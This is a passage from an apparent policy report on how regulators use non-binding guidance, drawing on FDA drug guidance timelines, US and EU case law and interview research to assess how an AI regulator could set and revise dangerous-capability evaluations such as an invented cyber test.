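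The averages also understate the agency's delays, because they include only documents that it finished. They cover final guidance from June 2009 to June 2014, and BioCentury (2015) reported that 171 drafts published before the end of 2013 were still not final. One document, on when two antibody drugs for a rare disease count as the same drug, took almost 15 years. The FDA said it had forgotten the document during a reorganisation. The agency had also withdrawn 47 outdated or unfinished documents, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

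Regulations took longer. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues studied the most important rules the FDA issued between 2000 and 2012 and found that the median rule took 7.3 years, as Medical Xpress (2014) reported. The two figures are not directly comparable because the 7.3 years include the work before the FDA published a proposal, whereas the figure for guidance counts only the time after a draft was published. But even if officials had spent two years drafting a typical drug guidance, the whole process would have taken about four years, a little over half as long as the median rule.

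The same comparison shows that the official steps can be a misleading guide to how long a document takes. On paper, a significant regulation needs about 300 days once the proposal is ready, less than half the time the FDA's drug centre took to finalise its guidance, which is supposed to be faster. The minimum for guidance is much shorter, since the FDA usually allows 60 to 90 days for comments and can sometimes skip this step. Most of the delay for both kinds of document comes from a shortage of staff time.

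These figures are more than ten years old, and the agency has tried to improve. A 2011 FDA report recommended ways to shorten the gap between draft and final guidance, according to the FDA's *Background* page on its guidance practices. The agency also publishes more guidance now. It announced an average of 101 guidance documents a year from 2005 to 2010, 173 a year from 2011 to 2019, and more than 190 in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the FDA's *Report and Plan on Best Practices for Guidance* (2024).

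But the FDA's website lists more than 2,700 draft and final documents. At 190 a year, the agency would need about 14 years to replace them all, even if it never wrote about a new subject. (It would actually take somewhat less time, because one announcement can cover several documents and the FDA makes many minor updates without announcing them.) In the same report, the FDA wrote only that it can "ideally" revise guidance more quickly than regulations. It let each centre decide which drafts to finish, because the same people also review companies' applications, and those reviews have deadlines. RAPS reported that the drug centre's 2026 agenda has 85 planned documents, many carried over from the previous agenda.

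The FDA's recent AI guidance has moved at a similar speed. Its guidance on planned changes to AI-enabled devices took 20 months to go from draft to final, and its broader draft on such devices still appears unfinished after 23 months. The law firm Epstein Becker Green found that the agency's centres differ widely in how long they take, so there may be faster centres to copy.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA sped up its guidance by issuing it for immediate use without waiting for comments, obtaining waivers from a law on government paperwork, and getting other parts of government to review its documents sooner. It could do this with its existing legal instruments once it had a reason to put guidance ahead of other work. An AI regulator could do the same for new test tasks, but it would have to use routinely the measures that the FDA treats as exceptional.

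Companies may also react to guidance before it is final. Four Republican senators complained that drafts often became the FDA's default policy, and that the agency had written to companies about "new thinking" found only in drafts. The FDA rejected the complaint, according to FDAnews. If the senators were right, guidance works faster than the averages suggest, because companies start to follow a draft as soon as they see it. But the draft would then take effect before the public had been consulted, so a regulator could not claim that the same text was both fast and consulted on.

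### Whether the diabetes tests got better

The FDA issued its 2008 diabetes guidance quickly, within six months of its advisers' meeting that July. The previous year, an analysis of 42 trials had suggested that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone raised the risk of a heart attack by 43 percent. The trials that companies were running could not have settled whether a drug raised that risk, because they typically lasted three to six months and enrolled few patients with heart disease. When the FDA reviewed three drugs around that time, it had data on 40 heart events for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin.

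The guidance recommended longer trials with older and sicker patients, and an independent committee to judge each possible heart event without knowing which treatment the patient had received. Later trials of the same three drugs recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621 events. The saxagliptin trial had 16,492 participants.

The extra events let the FDA rule out much smaller increases in risk. If a trial has two equal groups and finds no difference between them, the upper limit of the confidence interval is about 1.86 with 40 events, so the drug might still raise the risk by 86 percent. With 1,222 events, the upper limit is about 1.12.

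By October 2018, eight drugs had completed such trials, and none had shown an overall increase in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Some trials found a reduction, and RAPS reported that the FDA approved new uses for Jardiance and Victoza as a result. The trials also found possible harms that the limits were not designed to detect. Patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure more often, and patients on canagliflozin had more amputations.

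On this evidence, the FDA's revision made the test much better, although the concern that prompted it was weaker than it first seemed. In 2013, after a new analysis of a large trial, the FDA lifted its restrictions on prescribing rosiglitazone. Revising a test can be worthwhile even if the original concern later fades, as long as the new test is good enough to show that the concern was overstated.

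Deciding when to stop requiring the trials was harder. By 2018, companies had been running very large trials for a decade, and the agenda for the FDA's *Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee (EMDAC) Meeting* (2018) includes a talk whose title mentions 26 of them. The FDA asked its advisers whether companies should still have to rule out an unacceptable heart risk for every new diabetes drug, even if the drug's earlier trials had raised no concern. They voted 10 to 9 in favour, according to AJMC, a journal on managed care, though members on both sides wanted changes. BioCentury's *FDA panel backs shifting diabetes CV safety studies to premarket* (2018) attributed the close vote to a confusing question, and reported that the panel wanted to soften or drop the trials after approval and look harder for heart risks beforehand.

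In March 2020, the FDA (2020) withdrew the 2008 guidance and published a draft to replace it. The draft drops the fixed limits of 1.8 and 1.3. It recommends that companies test each drug for at least 4,000 patient-years in late-stage trials, with 1,500 patients taking it for at least one year and 500 for at least two. It also sets minimum numbers of patients who are over 65 or have heart or kidney disease. FDA official Lisa Yanoff said the earlier trials had given reassurance about heart safety and that the new approach would provide broader safety information.

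The change lets companies bring a drug to market without running a trial of 16,000 people to answer a question that eight earlier trials had answered the same way. But the large trials found benefits and harms that a smaller programme could easily miss. The FDA also seems never to have finalised the replacement, so companies have had only a draft to work from since 2020.

The 2008 guidance lasted a little over eleven years. That is slow but understandable for heart trials, since the saxagliptin trial followed patients for about two years and the FDA could not sensibly review its limits until several trials had finished. But one trial had shown a benefit to the heart by 2015, and the agency took three more years to consult its advisers and another year and a half to act. An AI regulator working at that pace would be far too late, because eleven years is about seven times as long as SWE-bench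 Verified lasted.

AI tests also show how a quick revision can go wrong. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Later that year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice. The best scores on the new test had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and the company estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. A regulator that had updated its guidance in February on OpenAI's advice would have replaced one faulty test with another.

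Some of the faulty tasks rejected correct solutions, which made models look weaker than they were, and others accepted incomplete ones, which made them look stronger. Rejecting correct solutions is the worse fault in a test for dangerous abilities, because a regulator may conclude that a model is safe when the scoring software has marked its correct answers wrong.

OpenAI could retract its advice as soon as it finished the audit, and a regulator that had named the test only in guidance could have followed quickly. So the episode supports keeping the names of particular tests out of binding rules. But it gives less support to the idea that each revision will be an improvement. The FDA had years of data on heart attacks and strokes to judge its change by. Someone revising an AI test every few months will often have to adopt the next version before anyone has had time to find its flaws.

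### Easy to improve, easy to weaken

New political leaders can also use the flexibility to make a test easier. They generally have to go through notice and comment again to change a pass mark set in a regulation, but if the mark is in guidance, they may be able to class the change as minor and make it immediately.

Suppose a new administration wants fewer models to need extra safeguards. The invented cyber test calls for them when a model succeeds in more than one attempt in ten on any network, and officials change "one" to "three". A model with a 30 percent chance of success in each of ten independent attempts on one of the networks would trigger the safeguards there about 85 percent of the time under the old wording and about 35 percent of the time under the new wording. Officials could get a similar result less visibly by reducing the token limit or the time for tuning prompts, and they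 could describe either change as saving money.

The FDA's experience after the 2017 change of president is an example of delay rather than weaker tests. RAPS reported that the agency released 17 draft and final guidance documents shortly before the inauguration and far fewer afterward. Rachel Sachs, a law professor, thought officials were waiting for the new commissioner to set priorities. A year with little new guidance can pass without much harm to generic drug testing. In AI testing, a year's pause would leave old prompts and token limits in place, making newer models look less capable than they are. The US institute that publishes AI testing practices has also had political changes.

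Outsiders cannot always tell whether a change weakens a test or corrects one that was too demanding. The FDA dropped its diabetes limits after eight reassuring trials and a public meeting, about as good a record as one could hope for, yet its advisers were still almost evenly divided. With less evidence or no meeting, the same change could have been a favour to the industry, and the new document might have looked much the same.

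Binding rules offer only partial protection, because a government that dislikes a rule can decline to enforce it. Guidance has the advantage that if one government changes a test, the next can restore it just as quickly. But companies may have released several generations of models in the meantime, and in some cases nobody can recall them.

The choice of tasks has to stay flexible because it goes out of date fastest. The level of acceptable risk has the least need to change every few months, and it is also what a new government would most want to change. Putting that level in the statute would remove the simplest way to weaken the test. Officials could still choose easier settings, so they would also need to run the old and new versions of the test on the same models and publish both results. If a model needed extra safeguards under the old version but not the new one, they would have to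 explain why. The FDA does less than this. In 2024 it again declined to answer comments on guidance in as much detail as it does for regulations, and promised a brief account of the main changes instead.

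## What "non-binding" means in law

Agencies usually sum up the legal status of their guidance in one word, "non-binding". That word covers several different things, because a document that no court would enforce against a firm may still limit the agency that wrote it, or influence a judge. Its legal force depends on four questions:

1. Can a regulator penalise a firm for departing from the document itself?
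2. Does the agency that wrote it have to follow it?
3. Does a court have to accept the agency's reading of the law?
4. Can someone who objects to the document ask a court to strike it down?

A valid American regulation binds firms, judges and the agency itself. Guidance has much less force, and American and European courts disagree about how much it has.

| Question | US guidance | EU guidelines and recommendations |
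|---|---|---|
| Enforceable against a firm? | No, only the statute or regulation behind it | No, only the legislation behind it |
| Binding on the agency? | Generally not | Partly: the Commission needs good reasons to depart from its own guidelines in a particular case |
| Must courts defer? | Rarely, but they may find it persuasive | No, but national courts must consider recommendations |
| Open to direct challenge? | Only if it has legal consequences | Only if it is really meant to bind |

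### When an American court treats guidance as a regulation

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires notice and comment for regulations but exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy". Most guidance is one or the other. An agency uses an interpretive rule to explain what it thinks an existing duty means, and a policy statement to announce how it plans to use its discretion. Suppose a statute requires developers to evaluate their models for cyber risk. The agency could issue an interpretive rule that an evaluation has to include tests with the model's refusals switched off. It could issue a policy statement that it will investigate the models with the highest scores first.

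It is hard for an agency to justify a specific number as an interpretation of a general rule. In *Hoctor v. USDA* (1996), a dealer in lions and tigers had put a six-foot fence around his property. The Department of Agriculture's regulation required enclosures to be sound enough to contain the animals, but in an internal memo the department told inspectors that the outer fence had to be at least eight feet high. A federal appeals court ruled that the department could not enforce the eight-foot rule, because that height could not be derived from a duty to contain the animals. Eight feet may have been a sensible choice, but so were other heights, and the department had to use notice and comment to make one compulsory. A pass mark of one attempt in ten has the same weakness. An agency can recommend it, as the FDA recommends its limits for generic drugs, but it can't claim that the number is an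 interpretation of the word "evaluate".

The best-known case on guidance that goes too far, *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (EPA), is also about testing. It was decided in 2000 by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against agencies. Under a 1992 EPA regulation, states had to write regular monitoring into a plant's pollution permit if the underlying emission standard had none. In 1998, the EPA went further in 19 pages of guidance, telling states to review the monitoring that many standards already contained and to add more if it was inadequate. Power companies and trade associations for the chemical and petroleum industries sued.

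The EPA replied that the challengers could not sue over a document that bound nobody. It pointed to the document's last paragraph, which described the text as "intended solely as guidance". The judges called this paragraph boilerplate, because the EPA had ended all its guidance with it since 1991, and looked instead at how the agency behaved. They listed several signs that a document is binding in practice: the agency treats it like a regulation, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies and state officials to believe that it will declare permits invalid unless they comply. State officials were already using this guidance to insist on instruments that measure smoke continuously, although the standard called for a trained observer to look at the plume.

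The EPA argued that the new monitoring was implicit in its 1992 regulation. The court disagreed and set the guidance aside because the agency had in effect amended the regulation without notice and comment. The court held that test methods and the frequency of testing are "surely 'substantive' requirements". A single smokestack test could cost tens of thousands of dollars, so moving from yearly to monthly tests would be expensive. The court added that a new way of measuring compliance can make the limit itself stricter.

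The same is true of AI tests. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, and the regulator counts a single success as dangerous. The test will find the model dangerous about 10 percent of the time with ten attempts, and about 63 percent of the time with a hundred. An agency could therefore make the test much stricter by raising the number of attempts, without changing the pass mark. On the court's reasoning, even settings that look purely technical belong in a regulation if firms must follow them.

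The Supreme Court has since rejected part of the legal basis for the decision. The D.C. Circuit used to require notice and comment whenever an agency significantly revised a settled interpretation of its own regulation, but the Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). The Department of Labor had advised in 2006 that typical mortgage loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay, and in 2010 that they were, without notice and comment either time. The justices ruled 9–0 for the department, according to SCOTUSblog's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not require notice and comment for interpretive rules, whether new or revised.

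An agency can therefore use guidance to change how it interprets an existing duty, but not to add a new one. An AI regulator could reverse its position on whether "evaluate" covers models that a company uses only internally, and publish the new interpretation the same day. It could not require every developer to make a hundred attempts through guidance alone.

### What the agency owes to its own guidance

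If an American agency promises to follow its own guidance, a court may invalidate the guidance. The FDA used to set "action levels" for contaminants that producers cannot keep out of food entirely. For aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, the level in corn was 20 parts per billion. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit found that the FDA had treated these levels as binding on itself and on producers. The levels were therefore regulations, and the FDA had issued them without the required notice and comment. The FDA later cited this decision when it refused to be bound by its guidance.

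Firms would like an agency to commit itself to a pass mark, but the more firmly it does so in guidance, the more likely a court is to find that it should have written a regulation. *Perez* gives firms some protection when an agency changes its interpretation. The agency may still make the change, but it has to justify it more fully if firms have relied heavily on the old interpretation or if the new one contradicts the agency's earlier findings of fact.

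### How much weight judges give to guidance

Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute under the *Chevron* doctrine, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges may still find guidance persuasive. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), they consider how carefully the agency studied the question, how well it reasoned and whether it has been consistent. An AI regulator that revised its tests every few months might look inconsistent, although it could answer that it was applying the same reasoning to models that had changed.

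Courts may defer more to guidance that interprets the agency's own regulation. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), they can defer to the agency's reading only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is reasonable. The reading must also be the agency's official and considered position on a matter within its expertise. A regulator might therefore get more deference for guidance that explains a short regulation requiring "adequate elicitation" than for guidance that interprets a statute directly.

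### Who can challenge a weak test

A court will normally hear a challenge to an agency's action only if the action is final. An action is final when the agency has finished deciding and its decision determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. In the *Appalachian Power* case, the EPA's guidance met both conditions because it reflected a settled position that the EPA expected states to impose on companies.

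Guidance that the agency actually treats as optional usually fails the second condition. The D.C. Circuit (2017) considered new EPA provisions on measuring particle pollution from certain projects. Both sides agreed that the provisions made a project slightly less likely to break legal limits. The court did not decide whether they were lawful, because the challengers had not shown that the provisions for finer particles would harm them, and the provisions for coarser particles bound neither the agency nor anyone else.

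Three years later, the court considered EPA guidance on "significant impact levels", the values officials use to decide whether pollution from a new plant is large enough to "cause or contribute to" a violation of air quality limits. The D.C. Circuit (2020) recounted that the EPA had put values of this kind in a regulation in 1987. The new values were only in guidance, and permitting officials remained free not to use them, so the court dismissed the environmental group's challenge. It also warned that officials could not justify a permit merely by citing the guidance.

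These decisions leave firms better placed than the public to challenge guidance. A firm that finds a recommended test too strict can depart from it and defend itself if the agency takes action, but someone who thinks the test is too weak has no comparable option. In the case about impact levels, opponents could at least contest individual permits later. AI developers mostly don't need permits, so if officials weakened the cyber test as described in the last section, a judge might never review the change.

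### Presidential orders from 2019 to 2026

Presidents have also tried to control how agencies use guidance before a dispute reaches court. The first Trump administration began with the Department of Justice, which brings many of the government's enforcement cases. According to the department's later account, Attorney General Jeff Sessions told its staff in November 2017 not to use guidance as a substitute for rulemaking.

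On 9 October 2019, President Trump extended the policy across the executive branch with two orders. In the first, *Promoting the Rule of Law Through Improved Agency Guidance Documents* (2019), he told agencies to treat guidance as non-binding "both in law and in practice". Agencies had to put all their current guidance in a searchable database, and could not keep a document in effect if they left it out. For significant guidance, they ordinarily had to allow at least 30 days for comments and obtain White House review. He also acknowledged in the order that a document can carry an "implicit threat of enforcement action" even with a disclaimer.

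The second order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Rule of Law Through Transparency and Fairness* (2019), dealt with enforcement. It required an agency to prove a violation by applying a statute or regulation. The agency could cite guidance only to explain how it understood the law, and only if it had published the document beforehand. Neither order gave firms a right they could enforce in court, and both exempted national security functions, which might have covered some work on AI and cyberattacks.

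Thirty-two departments and agencies wrote regulations in response to the first order, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Restoring Good Guidance Practices*. The institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, considers the FDA's older rules a rare success in this area. Most of the new regulations did not last long. President Biden revoked both orders on the day he took office in January 2021, according to Ballotpedia's *Presidential Executive Order 13892 (Donald Trump, 2019)*. The Department of Transportation repealed its regulation that April, and the Department of Justice removed its own in July.

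Four years later, on his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order rescinding the 2019 orders, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He did not expressly restore the 2019 orders, so it is doubtful that they are back in force. A final rule from the Department of Justice (2025), confirming that the department had removed, under Biden's order, its limits on guidance, was scheduled for publication the day after Trump revoked that order.

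On 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew the Department of Justice's 2021 policy in a one-page memo, *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025). She asked for a report within 30 days on how to eliminate improper guidance. In *DOJ's Shifting View of Guidance Documents*, the lawyers Burba and Mathur (2025) read the memo as reviving the substance of the Sessions policy and a related 2018 memo. Bondi mentions neither, and she states in a footnote that nobody may rely on the memo to create enforceable rights.

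The most detailed current rules on guidance are in the Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), which took effect on 27 May 2026. They cover the agency that regulates car safety, among others. Guidance must state that firms can comply in more than one way and, where appropriate, describe several ways. Enforcement lawyers may not use a firm's departure from guidance "as a basis for proving violations of applicable law". A firm that thinks they have done so can petition the department's general counsel, who may exclude evidence, remove the enforcement team or restart the case, but may also decline to consider the petition.

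These protections make guidance slower to write. At the Department of Transportation, significant guidance needs the Secretary's approval, White House review and usually at least 30 days of public comment. Guidance can count as significant merely because it raises "novel legal or policy issues", which a new test for dangerous AI abilities almost certainly would. The department allows exceptions for emergencies and good cause, but an AI regulator under similar rules would still lose some of the speed it wanted from guidance.

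By December 2026, how strictly an American agency had to treat guidance as optional depended partly on its department. Congress could make the rules uniform. *To Restore Separation of Powers, Agency Guidance Must be Reined In* (Schube, 2026) recommends the Guidance Clarity Act, a bill still pending in September that would require agencies to state on their guidance that it does not have the force of law. The bill would change little, since the D.C. Circuit ruled against the EPA even though the agency had been printing a similar disclaimer for nine years.

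### How the European Commission can bind itself

The EU's treaties give recommendations no binding force and do not list guidelines among the Union's legal acts. The European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines on general-purpose AI are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But it says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

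For example, under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The one-third figure comes from the guidelines, not the Act. Suppose a company uses a fifth, concludes that it is not a provider, and does none of the evaluations the Act requires of providers. If officials changed their minds, a company in the United States would have little basis for holding the agency to its guidance, but in the EU it could cite a case about heating pipes to argue that officials should follow the guidelines.

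*Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005) concerned several makers of district heating pipes that had run a cartel in the 1990s. The Commission fined them in October 1998 using guidelines it had published that January. The Court of Justice held that by publishing such guidelines and announcing that it will apply them, the Commission limits its own discretion. It can still depart from them in a particular case, but it must give reasons compatible with equal treatment. Otherwise it may breach general principles of EU law, including the protection of legitimate expectations.

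The Court held the Commission to its commitment, whereas the D.C. Circuit in the aflatoxin case took the FDA's commitment to its own numbers as a sign that the agency had skipped a required procedure. An AI developer can therefore rely on guidelines somewhat more safely in the EU.

This protection has limits. The pipe makers lost their main argument, that the Commission should not have applied the 1998 guidelines to earlier conduct. The Court said they should have foreseen that fines might rise. The case also concerned guidelines on how the Commission uses its own discretion, and the Commission has less control over what the AI Act means. If the Court of Justice decided that a modification using a fifth of the original computing power was enough to make a company a provider, the guidelines could not change that, although they might help the company argue for a lower fine. The Commission has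 also kept some discretion by saying that it will always need to assess each case individually.

National courts must consider some non-binding EU texts. Salvatore Grimaldi, who had worked in Belgium, wanted compensation for a hand condition that was not on the Belgian list of occupational diseases. He relied on Commission recommendations from the 1960s that urged governments to recognise more diseases. In *Grimaldi* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the recommendations gave him no enforceable rights, but that national judges must take them into consideration, especially when the recommendations help to interpret national law or supplement binding EU rules. A judge who has considered them may still decide not to follow them. This duty matters less when the Commission fines an AI developer, since EU courts review those decisions, but it could matter if a victim sues the developer in a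 national court.

Challenging a recommendation directly is difficult, even for a government. Belgium asked the EU courts to annul a 2014 recommendation on protecting people who gamble online, and lost in *Belgium v Commission* (2018) because the text was not intended to be binding. The Court of Justice left an exception for a text that is a recommendation only in name. Advocate General Michal Bobek, who advised the Court in the case, had argued that review should be wider because recommendations can influence people's behaviour without binding them.

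Non-binding EU guidelines can still be challenged indirectly, through a national court. The European Banking Authority had issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell products to consumers, and the French supervisor, the ACPR, announced that it would follow them. The French Banking Federation challenged that announcement in France's highest administrative court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. In *FBF v ACPR* (2021), the Court held that the federation could not have asked it to annul the guidelines directly, because they were not binding, but that it could rule on their validity when a national court asked. It upheld the guidelines.

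The Commission itself enforces the Act for general-purpose AI, so developers may have no announcement by a national supervisor to challenge. A developer would probably have to wait for a decision against it and then argue that the Commission had misread the Act. As in the United States, members of the public who thought the guidelines too lenient would have more trouble finding a decision to contest.

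### A developer skips a recommended test

Suppose an American statute requires developers to carry out an "adequate evaluation" of cyber risk before releasing a model. The regulator's guidance recommends the invented cyber test, with ten attempts on each of five company networks and two weeks of work on prompts. A developer makes only three attempts per network, does no work on prompts, sees no successful break-in and releases the model. Criminals then use it to shut down a hospital's computers.

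The regulator has to prove that the developer's shorter evaluation was inadequate, given what the developer could have known before the release. It isn't enough to show that the guidance recommended ten attempts and the developer made three. The attack alone isn't enough either, because a careful evaluation can miss a dangerous ability. If the developer had done no evaluation, the regulator would hardly need the guidance, because the developer would have broken the statute on any reading.

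The regulator could make a case that does not depend on the guidance, starting with statistics. Suppose later testing shows that, even without work on prompts, the model breaks into one of the five networks in 30 percent of attempts and never succeeds on the others. Three attempts on that network would all fail about 34 percent of the time (0.7³), compared with about 3 percent for ten attempts (0.7¹⁰). An expert could explain that a developer looking for a serious risk should not accept a one-in-three chance of missing an ability this strong. The regulator could add evidence that other developers made more attempts, or that the company's own engineers had warned that three were too few.

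The guidance could still help the regulator. If the regulator published the guidance before the release, it can cite it to show how it understood "adequate", even under rules as strict as the Department of Transportation's. A judge might find the explanation for the ten attempts persuasive. The guidance also makes it harder for the developer to claim that it had no warning. The Justice Department's 2018 memo restricted the use of guidance in enforcement, but still let lawyers show that a company knew about a legal duty by using evidence that it had read a document explaining that duty. At the Department of Transportation, the violator's knowledge also affects the size of the penalty.

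The developer might reply that it had used another method that was just as good. It might, for example, have run a thousand cheap tests of the individual steps in an attack and calculated from them that a complete attack was unlikely. The regulator would then have to explain what was wrong with the calculation, such as that the steps were easier to combine than the developer assumed or that the tests left out an important step. The guidance would not settle the question, because it may have been written without this method in mind.

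In the EU, the Commission would have to prove, before fining the developer, that it had breached the AI Act's duty to evaluate its model using protocols that reflect the state of the art. Guidelines or a Code of Practice could be evidence of what the state of the art was at the time. A provider that does not follow the Code has to argue that its own method is adequate, and the Commission assesses that argument. The developer would therefore have to defend its three attempts early on, but the Commission would still have to prove the breach.

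The hospital could also sue the developer for negligence, or failing to take reasonable care. In many American states, breaking a safety statute or regulation can be enough to establish negligence. Departing from guidance isn't enough, but courts often allow industry standards and government recommendations as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Their weight depends on the state and the document. A recommendation that most developers follow would probably persuade a jury more than one that nobody has adopted.

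The hospital would also have to show that skipping the full test caused the harm. With a 30 percent success rate on one network, the model would have triggered the invented test's extra safeguards about 85 percent of the time. If those safeguards had an even chance of stopping the criminals, the full test would have prevented the attack only about 43 percent of the time (0.85 × 0.5). That falls short of the usual standard in civil cases, "more likely than not", so a careless developer may not have to pay. Courts rarely calculate it this way, but they still have to decide whether the full test would probably have prevented the harm.

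European law sometimes distinguishes between binding and non-binding rules more explicitly. Under a 2024 directive on liability for defective products, including software, courts presume a product is defective if an injured person shows that it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient hurt in the attack could not use this presumption merely because the developer had ignored a recommended test, but could still offer the recommendation as evidence.

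Following the guidance would not necessarily have protected the developer either, unless a statute made compliance a safe harbour. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could reason the same way about a developer that ran last year's recommended test on this year's model, if its engineers knew the test had become too easy to show how much stronger the new model was.

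## Why firms follow guidance they may legally ignore

It is not in itself illegal for an American firm to depart from guidance, but in some industries almost all firms follow it. A former senior FDA official described two rules for getting a product approved: "first, find out what FDA wants", and then "do it and don't argue".

The official was speaking to Nicholas Parrillo, a Yale law professor who studied guidance for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures. Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) draws on interviews with 135 people across eight areas of regulation, while the few earlier interview studies had each covered only one area.

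### Who Parrillo interviewed

Parrillo asked contacts at the Administrative Conference who had experience with guidance, then interviewed those people and asked them for more names. He did not use a fixed questionnaire because he could not know in advance which problems would matter. Most interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and all took place between September 2016 and July 2017.

About 48 percent of the interviewees worked in industry, 26 percent were career officials, 19 percent came from unions and non-profit groups, and 7 percent belonged to none of these groups. Nearly half were experts on either the EPA or the FDA. The rest covered workplace safety, energy, agriculture, aviation, banking and federal health programmes outside the FDA.

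This method is good for finding out how the pressure on firms works, but it can't show how common the pressure is. Edward Rubin, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, accepts that limit. He still finds it convincing when several people with decades of experience call a practice widespread. But people recommended as experts on guidance have probably dealt with it more than the average firm has, and a small company that never reads guidance is unlikely to be recommended.

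Interviewees may also have reasons to shade their answers. An industry lawyer may prefer to say that clients have no choice but to follow guidance, while an official may prefer to call it optional. The most reliable findings are therefore those on which people with opposing interests agree. For example, advocates at Public Citizen, a consumer group that scrutinizes the FDA, agreed with industry that the agency has great leverage before it approves a product, though they thought compliance became a serious problem afterwards.

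### What makes firms comply

Parrillo found four main sources of pressure to follow guidance, starting with laws that require approval in advance. This pressure grows with the value of the approval, the firm's uncertainty about getting it, the cost of applying again and the agency's freedom to delay. A drug company may spend $100 million on studies before it learns whether the FDA accepts their design. A former official said that when a company asks to depart from guidance, the agency often replies that it can, "but it will be a review issue", so the company may use another method without any assurance that the results will count.

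A trade association official said that companies follow even draft guidance almost without exception when approval is at stake. That supports the senators' complaint that the FDA's drafts become its default policy.

Pesticides are a useful comparison because the same company deals with the same agency before and after approval. Before the EPA registers a pesticide, the manufacturer runs the studies that the guidance describes. Most registrations then last indefinitely unless the EPA cancels them through a long procedure. An EPA official said that if the agency wants something more after registration, the company is in a strong position to answer, "thanks, we're not interested".

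Firms also follow guidance to avoid delay. Carmakers cannot ship a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions, and a wait of a year or two can put them behind a competitor. A paper mill also needs a permit, but its old one stays valid while the EPA considers a renewal, so the mill can argue without having to shut down. Legislators can therefore make guidance less coercive by letting firms carry on while officials decide.

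Firms also feel pressure to stay on good terms with their regulator. Examiners from several agencies inspect American banks, and the largest banks have examiners on site all year. No bank can comply with every rule all the time, so banks want examiners to believe that any mistakes were honest ones. A former Federal Reserve official who had advised banks warned against telling an examiner that something "was only guidance". In one case, an examiner criticised a bank by citing an article he had written for the Federal Reserve's magazine. The bank's advisers thought this was improper, but the bank did not want to fight its examiner.

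A bank might still resist if enough money is involved. One interviewee who had worked in consumer finance thought a line of business worth $10 million or $20 million would not justify antagonising a regulator, but one worth $100 million might. She pointed out that many projects to serve poorer customers fall in the lower range. Guidance on risk can therefore stop these projects even if the law allows them.

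Firms are also divided internally. Compliance officers, whose job is to keep the firm within the rules, often want to stay on good terms with the agency. Rubin adds that they welcome guidance as useful information and gain importance within the firm by urging colleagues to follow it. They are also likely to be blamed if the agency rejects an unusual method, while someone else gets the credit if the method saves money.

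The last source is the risk of enforcement after the fact. It depends on the chance of detection, the cost of defending a case, the chance of losing it and the size of the penalty, all of which vary widely. Interviewees often noted that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has so few inspectors that it can visit the average workplace only about once every seventy years. Parrillo found that guidance has less influence on most of the employers OSHA regulates. It also has less influence in consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and on most nonbank finance companies.

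Guidance can influence firms even when the agency has few inspectors. A lawyer who represents pesticide makers said that the EPA's pesticide office has even less enforcement capacity than OSHA, relative to its task. Companies still work closely with that office on guidance because they need its approval for their next product.

### A simple model of the choice

These pressures fit into a simple calculation. A firm that cares only about money departs from guidance if

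saving > chance of rejection × loss if rejected

Suppose a developer can save $1.5 million by using its own cyber test instead of the recommended one. The regulator has to approve the model before release. If it rejects the test, the developer has to run the recommended one and release the model six months late, which costs $10 million a month, or $60 million in total. Using its own test is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of rejection is below 2.5 percent (1.5 ÷ 60). Even a developer that is 95 percent sure the regulator will accept its test should follow the guidance.

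Without the approval requirement, the developer can start selling at once. Suppose it pays $12 million in penalties and the cost of a new test if the regulator later finds the test inadequate. It can now accept up to a 12.5 percent chance of rejection.

| Situation (invented figures) | Chance of rejection | Loss if rejected | Expected loss | Depart to save $1.5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval needed before release | 10% | $60 million | $6 million | No |
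| Approval needed, but officials have said the method looks acceptable | 1% | $60 million | $0.6 million | Yes |
| No approval needed, and the regulator checks every test | 10% | $12 million | $1.2 million | Yes, narrowly |
| No approval needed, and the regulator checks one test in twenty | 0.5% | $12 million | $0.06 million | Yes |

The developer's method is equally good in every row. A developer that needs approval before release loses more if its method is rejected, which makes following the guidance worthwhile. When enforcement is weak, rejection is less likely, so departing from the guidance becomes worthwhile.

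In the last row, the regulator checks only one test in twenty, so even a method that it would certainly reject has an expected cost of just $0.6 million (5 percent of $12 million). The developer would save money overall by running a test it knew to be inadequate. To remove that incentive, the regulator would have to check more often or raise the loss to at least $30 million.

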